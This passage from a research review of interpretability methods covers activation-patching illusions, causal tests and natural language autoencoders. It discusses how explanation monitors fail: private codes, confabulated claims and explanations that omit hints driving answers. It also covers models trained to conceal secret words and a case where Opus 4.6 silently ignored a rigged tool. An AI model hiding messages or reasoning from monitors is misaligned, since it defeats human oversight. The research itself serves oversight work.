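Many concepts don't correspond to single neurons, so researchers often swap an activation only along one direction in activation space. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a swap can have the expected effect even when the direction plays no part in the model's normal processing.

Suppose a component's activation consists of two numbers. The first is −1 for negative sentences and 1 for positive ones, but later parts of the model don't use it. The second affects the output, but it is 0 on every ordinary input. The base prompt gives (−1, 0) and the source prompt gives (1, 0). Swapping either number between the prompts has no effect, because the first is unused and the second is 0 in both.

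Now the researcher swaps along the diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2. This moves the base activation along v until its position in that direction matches the source's:

patched = base + [(source − base) · v] v = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The difference in the first number determined how far the activation moved. Because the move was diagonal, it also changed the second number to 1, which changed the output, even though neither number normally carries the concept to the output.

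In Makelov and colleagues' version, a third number carries the concept. On an input x, the activation is (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. If x is −1 in the base and 1 in the source, swapping the third number changes the output from −1 to 1. Swapping along the diagonal of the first two gives (0, 1, −1), and the output is again 1, so one cannot tell from the output alone which swap found the real path.

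Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. The model's answer depends on a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. Earlier research had traced this signal through attention heads and found that a nearby MLP layer, an ordinary layer of neurons, contributed very little. The researchers used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to have the desired effect when swapped, to train one direction in the MLP layer and another in the model's running state. The table shows how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, where 100% means the preference disappeared.

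| Swap | MLP layer | Running state |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part is the part that the next weights turn into zero. For the running state, the researchers used the weights of three heads that read the signal as the next weights. An MLP layer has many disconnected directions. This one has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so changes in at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect.

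In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on the disconnected part, and swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened the correct answer. The researchers also found a direction with a larger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't require anything the layer learned.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defended distributed alignment search, which members of their team had developed. Their main objection is that a genuine path can fail the same test. In the three-number network, the third number is the genuine path, but the output ignores some changes that involve it, such as raising it by 2 while lowering the second number by 1. Part of the direction (0, 0, 1) is a change of this kind, and removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base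 of 1 and a source of 5, swapping the third number gives an output of 5, but Wu and colleagues get only 1.8 when they use the remaining direction instead.

The result of 1.8 depends on not rescaling the remainder. Wu and colleagues expected the loss to grow if the remainder was rescaled to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their experiments, but rescaling gives an output of 5, with no loss. The diagonal's remainder lies on the same line, so it also gives 5 when rescaled. The test therefore cannot separate the real path from the false one in this small network, because both directions pass with rescaling and lose most of their effect without it.

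Wu and colleagues also found the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Swapping the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the running state, and they read 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They warned that the preference measure can halve when the probability of the correct name drops only from 0.505 to 0.5025. The actual result was less extreme than that example. The model initially favoured the correct name by about 33 to 1 on average, and losing 46.7% of that preference leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argued that an effect of this size matters because several components often contribute to one signal.

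Both sides agree that such directions are common but disagree about what they mean. Wu and colleagues see them as facts about the network's geometry that a good method should find. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel, so a swap along one direction disturbs only one of them. They think this is unlikely, partly because the effect also appears with random weights.

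The answer depends partly on the purpose of the explanation. Someone who only wants to control the output can use either kind of direction. For a claim about what the MLP layer normally contributes, the most informative comparison is between 46.7% for one direction and −8% for the whole layer, because it doesn't depend on how anyone divides the direction.

### Important components that look unused

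Ablation can miss an important component when another one compensates for its loss. Suppose a component adds 3 points to the score of the correct answer, and a backup component adds nothing. If a researcher removes the first component, the backup adds 2.5 points and the score falls by only 0.5. The first component then looks unimportant, even though it supplied all 3 points in the normal run. Makelov and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which normally inactive components compensated in this way in large language models, and GPT-2 small has backup heads for the name-completion task. A researcher can check for compensation by recording how later components respond to the ablation, or prevent it by holding them at their normal values.

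A test can also miss a concept that is spread over many components. Wu and colleagues looked for the name-order signal in the 12 attention heads of one layer of GPT-2 small. Swaps in any single head changed the answer as predicted in 0% of cases, but swaps along a direction across the heads' combined output did so in about 48%. Anyone testing only single heads would have concluded that none of them carried the signal. Leaving out one head at a time was more informative, because accuracy fell most without the two heads that earlier research had identified.

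The result can also depend on what is measured. In Munigety's experiment, one head restored 102% of the preference for a name. The same head scored 0% by itself when Wu and colleagues tested whether the model's answer changed. The two experiments used different swaps, which may explain the difference, but the relative scores of two names can also shift a lot while a third name remains the model's answer.

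Munigety's other main result, that the model stayed 98% accurate without 15 name features, may also be due to name information stored elsewhere. Those features accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activation, compared with 99.7% for the full SAE. Not all of the remaining variation concerns names, but there is enough of it that other features could easily encode them.

### States the model never enters by itself

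In the two-number example, the component never reaches the patched activation (0, 1) on ordinary input. Something similar happened in GPT-2 small, where the MLP layer's output barely depended on the order of the names before the swap but depended strongly on it afterwards.

Steering carries the same risk, especially at strengths far above the natural maximum. Suppose a researcher fixes the invented "years" neuron at 50, ten times its usual level, and the model starts writing about medieval history. Later layers have never received such a large signal from this neuron, so the result is weak evidence of what the neuron does at 3 or 4. The evidence would be stronger if the effect already appeared within the normal range and grew steadily with the activation.

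Checking the range of one activation is not always enough. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, point out that an intervention can put the model into a state that it naturally enters only on other inputs. An unusual state can also be harmless if its differences from a normal one don't affect later layers. The intervention is harmful when it opens a path to the output that the model doesn't use on the inputs in question.

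A successful steering experiment can fit several descriptions of the state it altered. Šekrst and Geld discuss an experiment in which researchers altered an activation to replace the idea that even numbers are rewarded with the idea that they are penalised, and the model's choices changed. The researchers took this as evidence that they had altered the model's belief. But the activation could also represent the instructions the model had received, or a tendency to produce certain outputs, and the intervention would have the same effect.

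### Several explanations can pass the same test

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for this problem in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can compute this in different ways, for example by checking that at least one input is 1 but not both, or by checking separately for "1 and 0" and "0 and 1".

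The researchers took two candidate algorithms and searched for neurons whose activations could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. A match counted as perfect if every swap of activations changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. In a separate search, they found 85 parts of the network that could each compute XOR alone, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations per part.

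The 159 matches cover just two algorithms, so most must differ only in where they locate the steps. Someone who only wants to know how the network computes its answer may not need the location, but does need to know which algorithm the network uses, and the test did not show which one. The number of explanations was higher for larger networks and lower for networks trained on several tasks at once. Language models are much larger but also learn many more tasks, so it is hard to predict how severe the problem is for them.

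The test becomes even less selective if researchers can transform the activations freely before swapping them. Distributed alignment search normally rotates the activation space so that a concept spread over many neurons lines up with one coordinate, then swaps that coordinate and rotates everything back. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any reversible function in place of the rotation. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, a network that solves a task will then pass the test for any algorithm that solves it. One assumption is that the activations preserve all the information in the input. A complicated enough function can then recognise each input and move its activation to wherever it will produce the required output, so the explanation credits the network with computation that the function performs.

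In an experiment on name completion, non-linear functions reached 100% accuracy even on language models with random weights, but their accuracy was low when the test prompts contained names absent from training. The accuracy of linear functions followed the model's real ability more closely and came near 100% only once the model had learned the task.

Defenders of causal tests therefore restrict them, usually by allowing only rotations or other linear functions. This assumes that the model stores the concept along straight directions. Testing on new names and sentence patterns guards against functions that have memorised the examples. Makelov and colleagues also recommend working in the running state, because information cannot bypass it as it bypassed the MLP layer. Preferring the simplest explanation helps less, since Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity did not identify a unique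 explanation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests checking whether different methods converge on equivalent features and whether those features stay the same across domains.

An intervention test can mislead even when the function is linear. Sutter, Yao and colleagues trained a linear function on a language model to fit a made-up grammar rule in which a female subject takes a plural verb ("The woman next to the counter are"). Swaps still shifted the model towards the verb form the rule predicted. The function had combined a direction that distinguishes gender with one that controls the verb, much like the diagonal in the two-number example.

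The same thing happened with a rule that, unlike the previous one, someone might propose as an explanation. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might use an internal signal to carry the 1 into the tens column. If so, replacing that signal with the "no carry" signal from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found a linear function whose swaps worked well, then mapped how the answer changed across the two dimensions involved. Sums with and without a carry differed along one direction, but the answer changed along a perpendicular one. For real subject-verb agreement, by contrast, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching verb. Ablating the two carry dimensions also reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, although the rest of the model compensating for the ablation could explain that result by itself.

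### Controls that make an intervention informative

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes a standard for claims about mechanisms. The researcher repeats the intervention with a control that is as similar as possible but carries no information about the concept, and counts only the effect beyond the control's. The paper applies this standard to the question of whether a model explaining its answer draws on the information that produced the answer. Each prompt stated that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This raised the rate of that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models, but their explanations rarely mentioned the expert.

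*Random directions* show how much effect any similar change would have. In Llama 3.2 3B, Eftekharizadeh fitted directions that identified which option the expert had named, then removed them. This shifted the start of the model's explanation only 0.28% as much as changing the expert's choice in the prompt did, but clearly more than removing random directions with similar statistics did. Eftekharizadeh then repeated the fitting with scrambled labels, which produced directions that carried no information about the expert's choice. These reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. Scrambling also changed the structure of the data somewhat, so the comparison isn't perfect. Still, random directions are too weak a control when the tested direction comes from a fitting procedure.

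*Matched components* serve the same purpose for neurons, heads and layers. They should come from the same layer as the tested components, be of the same type and have similar general importance. In an early test with a different kind of hint in the prompt, 24 of 476 components accounted for 91% of the hint's influence on the answer, 2.85 times as much as a matched random set. When Eftekharizadeh scored the effect over the whole text instead of at one position, the ratio fell to 1.28.

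Activation swaps also need a matched source for comparison. Copying activations from the answering stage into the explaining stage moved the explanation by 0.194 when the source contained the original expert's choice, and by 0.189 when the expert had named a different option. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting an activation, regardless of which option the expert had named.

Interventions within *natural activation ranges* keep the model close to states it enters on its own. Researchers should also report the size of each change, because directions of equal length can produce very different changes. Llama 3.2 1B passed Eftekharizadeh's criterion on one measure, but the changes along the tested directions were about three times as large as those for the scrambled control and twelve times as large as those for the random one. This difference in size might explain the larger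 effect.

*Predictions fixed in advance* prevent researchers from trying components, prompts and strengths until something works. In the same 1B model, removing the tested directions had an apparent effect of 0.0018 on the data that Eftekharizadeh used to finalise the design, but the estimate on the final test data was −0.0006, indistinguishable from zero. Such a failure means only that the tested path is "not established", since the model may use another path.

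The prediction also has to exclude some outcomes. Before ablating the name features, Munigety registered a hypothesis that allowed the model to lose its preference for the right name, keep part of it or be unaffected, so no result could have contradicted it. Šekrst and Geld describe a much sharper test, in which researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed the feature for Texas and put one for California in its place, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. General damage could have produced many wrong answers, but only Sacramento fitted the explanation. The features came from a substitute model trained to imitate Haiku, which leaves some doubt about how well they describe the original, but Haiku itself gave the new answer.

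## Explanations checked by rebuilding the activation

Testing explanations by intervention requires a separate experiment for each claim. It takes less work to check whether a description contains enough information to recover the activation it describes. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) use this check as their training signal. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026) and trained NLAs for three Claude models. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), defines a good explanation as one that leads to an accurate reconstruction.

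An NLA explanation describes the whole activation of one layer at a single token, whereas a label such as "years" describes one neuron across many texts.

### How an NLA works

An NLA has two models. The verbaliser writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that description. Both start as copies of the subject model, which stays unchanged. Each training step has four parts.

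1. The subject model reads a text, and the researchers record its activation h at one token, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through. They rescale h to a length of 1.
2. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector, with h inserted where the numbers for one of the words would normally go. It writes an explanation z, which consists of a few short passages.
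3. The reconstructor reads z and produces an estimate of the activation, AR(z). It has only the subject model's layers up to the one that produced h, plus a final adjustment that it learns in training.
4. The training algorithm updates both models to reduce the squared distance between h and AR(z).

The quantity to minimise is therefore

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

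FVE = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose that always guessing h̄ gives an average squared error of 0.5, and the NLA's error is 0.15. The FVE is then 0.7. The NLAs in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Unmodified copies of the subject model are a poor starting point because the verbaliser, which has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the features a language model would use to predict what comes next, ending with a description of the final token. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This "warm start" gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. The explanations therefore begin as Claude's guesses about what another model might be computing,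 which the researchers acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

Reinforcement learning then improves the verbaliser. For the open models, the verbaliser writes several explanations of the same activation and receives a higher reward for those that lead to a smaller error. If one explanation leads to an error of 0.2 and another to 0.4, training makes the first more likely, regardless of their content. A penalty also discourages the verbaliser from straying too far from how it wrote after the warm start.

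Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the loss does not require explanations to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the FVE rose. The warm start and the penalty keep the explanations in fluent English.

### Checks on the trained explanations

Since the loss doesn't require meaningful text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for meaning separately. They first checked whether a reader could use the explanations to answer questions about the original text. Performance improved during training, though sometimes only slightly. On classification questions, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. They note that a model given the full text would probably do well on all these questions, so the results are more useful for comparing NLAs than for showing that an NLA reveals something new.

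The researchers also tested whether the verbaliser and reconstructor had learned to communicate through a hidden code, using details such as word choice or the order of passages that would mean nothing to a person. They paraphrased explanations, shuffled their passages or translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the meaning of the text. It fell much more when they cut explanations to two or three sentences or removed contradictory claims, but those changes also remove information.

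A third check compared the explanations with the SAE features active at the same token. The two generally agreed, but the NLA's claims were often more specific than the features, so the agreement provides little support for the details.

Finally, the researchers deleted individual claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim about the text worsened it more on average than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. Both trends were noisy, so the effect of deleting a particular claim was only weak evidence of whether it was true. A simpler check was whether a claim appeared in the explanations of several nearby tokens, since such claims were more likely to be true.

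### Editing an explanation to steer the model

The reconstructor also allows a new kind of intervention, in which someone edits the explanation, converts the original and edited versions into activations, and uses the difference between them to steer the subject model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA explanation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

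The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the explanation. If Δ is the edited reconstruction minus the original one, they replaced the model's activation h at the line break with

h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength. At a strength of 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

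This shows that the reconstructor can turn words into directions that affect the model's output in a related way. It is weaker evidence that the model had been planning to write "rabbit", because a push from "rabbit" towards "mouse" might produce "mouse" even without such a plan. The researchers also tried replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where they could use a layer that earlier research had linked to planning rhymes. The choice of layer may therefore explain the failure in Opus.

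The effect of changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the even-number experiment is harder to explain as simply promoting a word. The edited text did not tell the model to write an odd number, but odd answers became more common than after steering with a random vector. However, the behaviour depended heavily on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the experiment through Anthropic's public interface.

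### False claims in fluent explanations

The explanation of the couplet also contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. Such confabulations are common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract checkable claims from the Opus 4.6 NLA's explanations and compare them with the text. Michael Zhang and Alex Turner, who later tested the method, cite the study as finding that 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of claims about named entities and 24% of claims about details.

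The false claims were usually related to the subject. For one text about Korean historical records, the explanation named a record that the text did not mention. Anthropic therefore advises reading NLA explanations for themes and confirming findings with other methods. Reading for themes helps with false details, but more than a third of the claims about themes were also wrong.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found higher rates in the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. A judge model split each explanation into claims and checked them against the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. In one example, the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation gave three wrong names. The judge considered only the source text, so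 it might have marked correct claims about the model's plans as unsupported. That would not explain the claims that contradict the text.

The same explanations were still informative. A second judge, which saw the explanation but not the text, answered classification questions with 79% to 86% accuracy. It also picked the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

To check that this reflected more than the general topic, Lek and colleagues used pairs of similar texts with different answers, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They compared the probability that a judge gave to the right answer after reading the matching explanation and after reading the explanation of the other text. When they trained new NLAs for three open models, the average difference in log probability rose from 0.6–1.1 after the warm start to 1.2–2.4 within a few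 hundred updates. A difference of 1.2 means the right answer was about three times as probable with the matching explanation as with the other one, and 2.4 means about eleven times.

In these new NLAs, confabulation and writing defects also rose as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims in the Claude NLAs, so the increase may depend on the model. Neither result suggests that training for reconstruction removes false claims.

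Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested how much a reader can learn from explanations of this quality. One model wrote a short, true account of part of a conversation and eight rival accounts, each with one or two claims changed, for example from trademark to copyright. Another model read the NLA explanation and had to find the true account. The score compares this reader with one given an explanation of a different conversation, and measures the improvement as a share of the maximum possible. If the reader with the mismatched explanation ranks the true account above 60% of its rivals, a score of 25% means ranking it above 70% of them.

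Readers who saw the explanation scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B, while readers who saw the conversation scored 92% to 100%. Readers did much better when they used the explanations to pick the right conversation from several, scoring 58% to 74% for Qwen. A description can therefore be specific enough to identify its source without telling a reader which of two similar claims about that source is true.

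### An NLA trained to start from false statements

Zhang and Turner directly tested whether good reconstruction requires true claims. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's code and changed only what Claude wrote for the warm start. Denamganaï cites the experiment as evidence that true claims are not required.

The researchers first added an irrelevant sentence to every summary, "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." After the warm start, the verbaliser reliably repeated it. Reinforcement learning ran for about 780 updates and removed the sentence from all explanations within the first 100. The researchers then asked Claude to work a love of Carthage into the content of the summaries. Mentions of Carthage fell to 9% of explanations after 100 updates and 0.6% after 200. Explanations have a length limit, so words that are the same for every activation take up space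 that could hold information useful for reconstruction.

In the main experiment, Zhang and Turner asked Claude to make false statements related to each text. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The researchers trained one NLA on such statements and another on normal summaries. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the claims in both NLAs' explanations of 1,000 new texts, giving partial credit where a claim was partly right. (Zhang and Turner call claims that are true of the text "plausible", which is not how Jacovi and Goldberg use the word.)

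| | Started from normal summaries | Started from false statements |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end of training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the text after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Claims true of the text at the end of training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false statements eventually reconstructed activations almost as well as the normal NLA, but nearly all its claims were still false. The normal NLA became less truthful as its reconstruction improved. FVE was therefore almost useless for telling which NLA made more true claims, even though the normal one made about ten times as many.

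Qwen2.5-7B is a small, old model, and Zhang and Turner used 20,000 documents where Anthropic had used 100,000. Their normal NLA also made far fewer true claims than the one for Opus 4.6, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger models. But the smaller dataset probably wasn't the only cause of Qwen's low rate of true claims, because Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the claims by Anthropic's own Qwen NLA were unsupported or contradicted. The Opus NLA had a lower FVE, 0.61, even though its claims were more accurate.

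### Why reconstruction tolerates false claims

Part of the reason is that the reconstruction depends mostly on the explanation's last paragraph, which usually quotes the final token and describes what should follow, as the warm-start instructions specified. Removing that paragraph from explanations of Gemma 3 12B's activations raised the reconstruction error far more than removing all the other paragraphs. Zhang and Turner also trained an NLA on only the last paragraph of each summary, and it reached an FVE of 0.67. Even when Claude was making false statements, it almost always quoted the final token correctly, so the reconstructor could still learn from the quotation.

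Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured how much specific claims matter. For the released Qwen NLA, the test replaced one claim at a time with a false alternative, such as a different date. If z is the explanation and z′ is the version with the changed claim, the effect on the reconstruction is

effect = r(z) − r(z′)

where r is 0 for a reconstruction no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. The explanations averaged 0.84. Of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2% had an effect larger than 0.05. The test misses some claims that matter, since in a check with a topic that the activation was known to contain, it recovered the topic only 28% of the time. But reconstruction also survived paraphrasing and collapsed without the content words, so it seems to rely on the general subject. Many of the specific facts may not be in the activation at all, because a probe recovered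 them about three times less accurately than the general subject.

A false claim can also help the reconstructor. If a text is about the Joseon dynasty, an explanation that names the wrong Joseon king still points to Korean history. Dingeto found a more extreme case in small artificial models, where the content of every activation was known. In all five runs with standard training, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which a false statement reliably stood for something else. In one run, the code used a fact that the model had not yet read.

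To detect these codes, Dingeto passed the explanations to a second reconstructor that had not trained with the verbaliser. The false statements lost most of their effect, while the true ones kept theirs. Paraphrasing would not expose such a code, because a paraphrase keeps the false meaning that carries the information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' rewording tests are therefore good evidence against codes based on style or word order, but much weaker evidence against codes based on false claims.

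Denamganaï proved that no reconstruction score can rule out private codes. Suppose someone modifies an NLA so that the verbaliser swaps the words "rabbit" and "mouse" in its text, and the reconstructor swaps them back before processing it. Every reconstruction stays the same, so the FVE does too, but a person now reads about a mouse when the activation is about a rabbit. The same argument works for any reversible change to the text. The proof doesn't show that training usually produces such codes, and Denamganaï found signs of a private code in only one of the two real NLAs tested.

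Reconstruction can also fail to reward true information. Lek and colleagues show this with four equally likely activations, each of length 1, pointing right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). If the reconstructor's estimate u also has length 1, its average squared error is

average of ‖h − u‖² = 2 − 2(m · u)

where m is the average of the activations that are still possible after reading the explanation. The best estimate points in the same direction as m, so the lowest possible error is 2 − 2‖m‖. It depends only on the average.

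Without an explanation, all four activations are possible, m is zero and the lowest error is 2. If the verbaliser writes "horizontal", which is true, it rules out two of the four. The remaining two, right and left, still average to zero, so the error stays at 2. "Right or up" also rules out two possibilities, but the remaining two average to (0.5, 0.5), and the error falls to about 0.59. The two statements are equally informative, but only the second earns a reward. Real activations are much more complicated, but the example shows that the verbaliser may earn no reward for including something true and useful.

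### Identifying a state and explaining it

All the false claims in these studies were about the text, so someone can check them against it. Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem is worse for claims about what a state does, because reconstruction only requires the explanation to identify the state. In their "sorry" example, the apologetic words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation, and the claim about softening bad news may not change the reconstruction. Replacing that claim with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as much as the new words changed the reconstructed activation.

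True claims can differ in the same way. Šekrst and Geld compare "the state where Dallas is" with "the Lone Star State". Both identify Texas, but only the first helps explain how the model got from Dallas to Austin. If a reconstructor recovered only the idea of Texas from each, both phrases would receive the same score.

They interpret the claim-deletion experiment the same way. False claims related to the text were more useful to the reconstructor than unrelated ones, as one would expect if it was responding to how close the words were to the right subject. If it were responding to truth, both kinds should be equally useless. The deleted claims were also all about the text, so the experiment did not test claims about what the model was doing.

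Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses, and they do not treat a good reconstruction as proof. In several cases, independent evidence supported what the explanations suggested. For example, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began. This led the researchers to look for faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

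In another case, a rigged tool gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492 to a problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and was relying on that answer. An attribution graph, which estimates how features influence a particular output, showed the same thing. These cases are good evidence that NLA explanations can contain true claims about what a model is doing, but the confirmation came from the other methods. The cases also can't be used to estimate how often the explanations are true, because the researchers selected them as illustrations.

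Šekrst and Geld suggest building such checks into the procedure. An NLA would report the part of an explanation that identifies a state separately from the part that describes what the state does. Someone would then edit the second part and see whether the reconstruction changed. If it stayed the same, the reconstruction score would provide no support for the claim about what the state does. If it changed, the difference could be used to steer the model, as in the rhyme experiment, to test whether the claim correctly predicts the effect. This would be most useful where no other evidence is available, such as when a model may be hiding an objective, but it would have the usual problems with steering.

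### Whether the text reflects the subject model's knowledge

A verbaliser is a full language model, so it can add information from its own training. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, studied this in two earlier methods. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt and has a model complete it, while LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations. A typical task was to name the currency of a country mentioned in the text.

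Li and colleagues compared both methods with a model that received the original text and the question but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, this model answered 64% of questions correctly, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes answered 38% correctly. With Ministral 8B, it answered 68% correctly, compared with 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes. A high score on these tasks is therefore not evidence that a method has extracted information from the activations beyond what is in the text. In another experiment, the verbaliser had factual information that the subject model lacked, and it often used its own information to answer.

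Li and colleagues did not test NLAs, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their verbaliser could also make inferences beyond what an activation contains. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the subject model, with the same knowledge, so a correct statement about the world could come from either model.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence that NLA text follows the activation. They gave the four released NLAs combined activations that had no text of their own. For example, adding the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracting the one for "man" should give something close to "queen". Across about 30,000 such analogies, the explanations named the target word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. When the activation for the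 third word ("woman" in this example) never produced the target word alone, the explanations still named it 77% to 82% of the time.

The researchers also used models that others had trained to conceal a secret word. For each one, they subtracted the original model's activation from the trained model's and gave the difference to the original model's NLA. The explanations revealed the secret word for most of the models, and the most informative tokens came before the user's prompt. The word was not in the text, so the NLA must have obtained it from the activations. Recovering the word does not explain what the model does with it.

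Denamganaï's second experiment tested whether NLA explanations reveal part of the model's reasoning. The subject model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then answered them again without it. Comparing the two runs showed whether the hint had caused the answer, which nobody could tell from the text alone. A linear probe could find this information in the activation, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and models that read them recovered little of this information. A reader who concluded from the explanation that the hint had not influenced the answer would often have been wrong.

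### Changing what training rewards

Lek and colleagues tried to fix the problem of averages with a method they call Flow-NLA. Instead of estimating the activation from the explanation alone, the reconstructor also sees a noisy version of it:

noisy activation = a·h + b·ε

where ε is random noise and a² + b² = 1. Its task is to remove the noise with the help of the explanation. The reward combines its errors over many noise levels, from almost pure noise to an almost clean activation.

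In the four-direction example, suppose that h points right and the noise moves it to a point halfway between right and up. Without an explanation, the best estimate lies between the two. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up, so the estimate moves towards h and the error falls. This information did not reduce the original loss, but it now earns a reward.

Lek and colleagues compared Flow-NLA with the standard method on three models. The table shows the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted by the source text.

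| Subject model | Anthropic's released NLA | New NLA with standard training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Classification accuracy differed by less than one percentage point from that of the new standard NLAs, and writing defects were also less common. The improvement is substantial, but most claims were still unsupported or wrong. The new reward credits information about the activation, which a false claim can still provide.

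Dingeto tried rewarding the verbaliser for claims that affected the reconstruction. Its scores on the reward rose because it restructured its sentences, but a separate test found no improvement in the claims themselves. Dingeto then changed the subject model instead. The method, RECAP, adds small linear classifiers during training that must read chosen facts from the model's activations. The training loss becomes

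total loss = language-modelling loss + w × classifier loss

where w sets the weight of the second term. This encourages the model to store those facts in a form that a new probe can read later.

In the artificial models, new verbalisers then stated the chosen facts almost perfectly, and the private codes disappeared. The results were weaker for Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on real text. With 64 chosen words, a new probe was good at detecting whether each was present, though the model became slightly worse at predicting text. A new verbaliser stated the facts correctly only 44% to 46% of the time.

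The probe was more useful as a check on the verbaliser. Given a true claim and a false one about the chosen content, it ranked the true claim higher 96% of the time, compared with 82% without RECAP. Dingeto then edited explanations to contain false claims while keeping the reconstruction score as high as possible. The edits removed about 87% of the score penalty for false claims. The probe still ranked true claims above false ones 95% of the time, while a probe on the ordinary model did no better than chance. This protection covers only facts that someone chose before training, and "the text mentions this word" is much easier to define in advance than a hidden objective.

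## Whether explanations help predict and audit a model

An overseer reads explanations to find out what a model will do or what is wrong with it. Researchers can test directly whether explanations help by giving one reader an explanation and another reader none, then comparing how well they predict the model's behaviour or find a planted flaw. The researchers don't need to know what happens inside the model, because they can check predictions against its behaviour and already know what the flaw is.

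### Predicting a model's other answers

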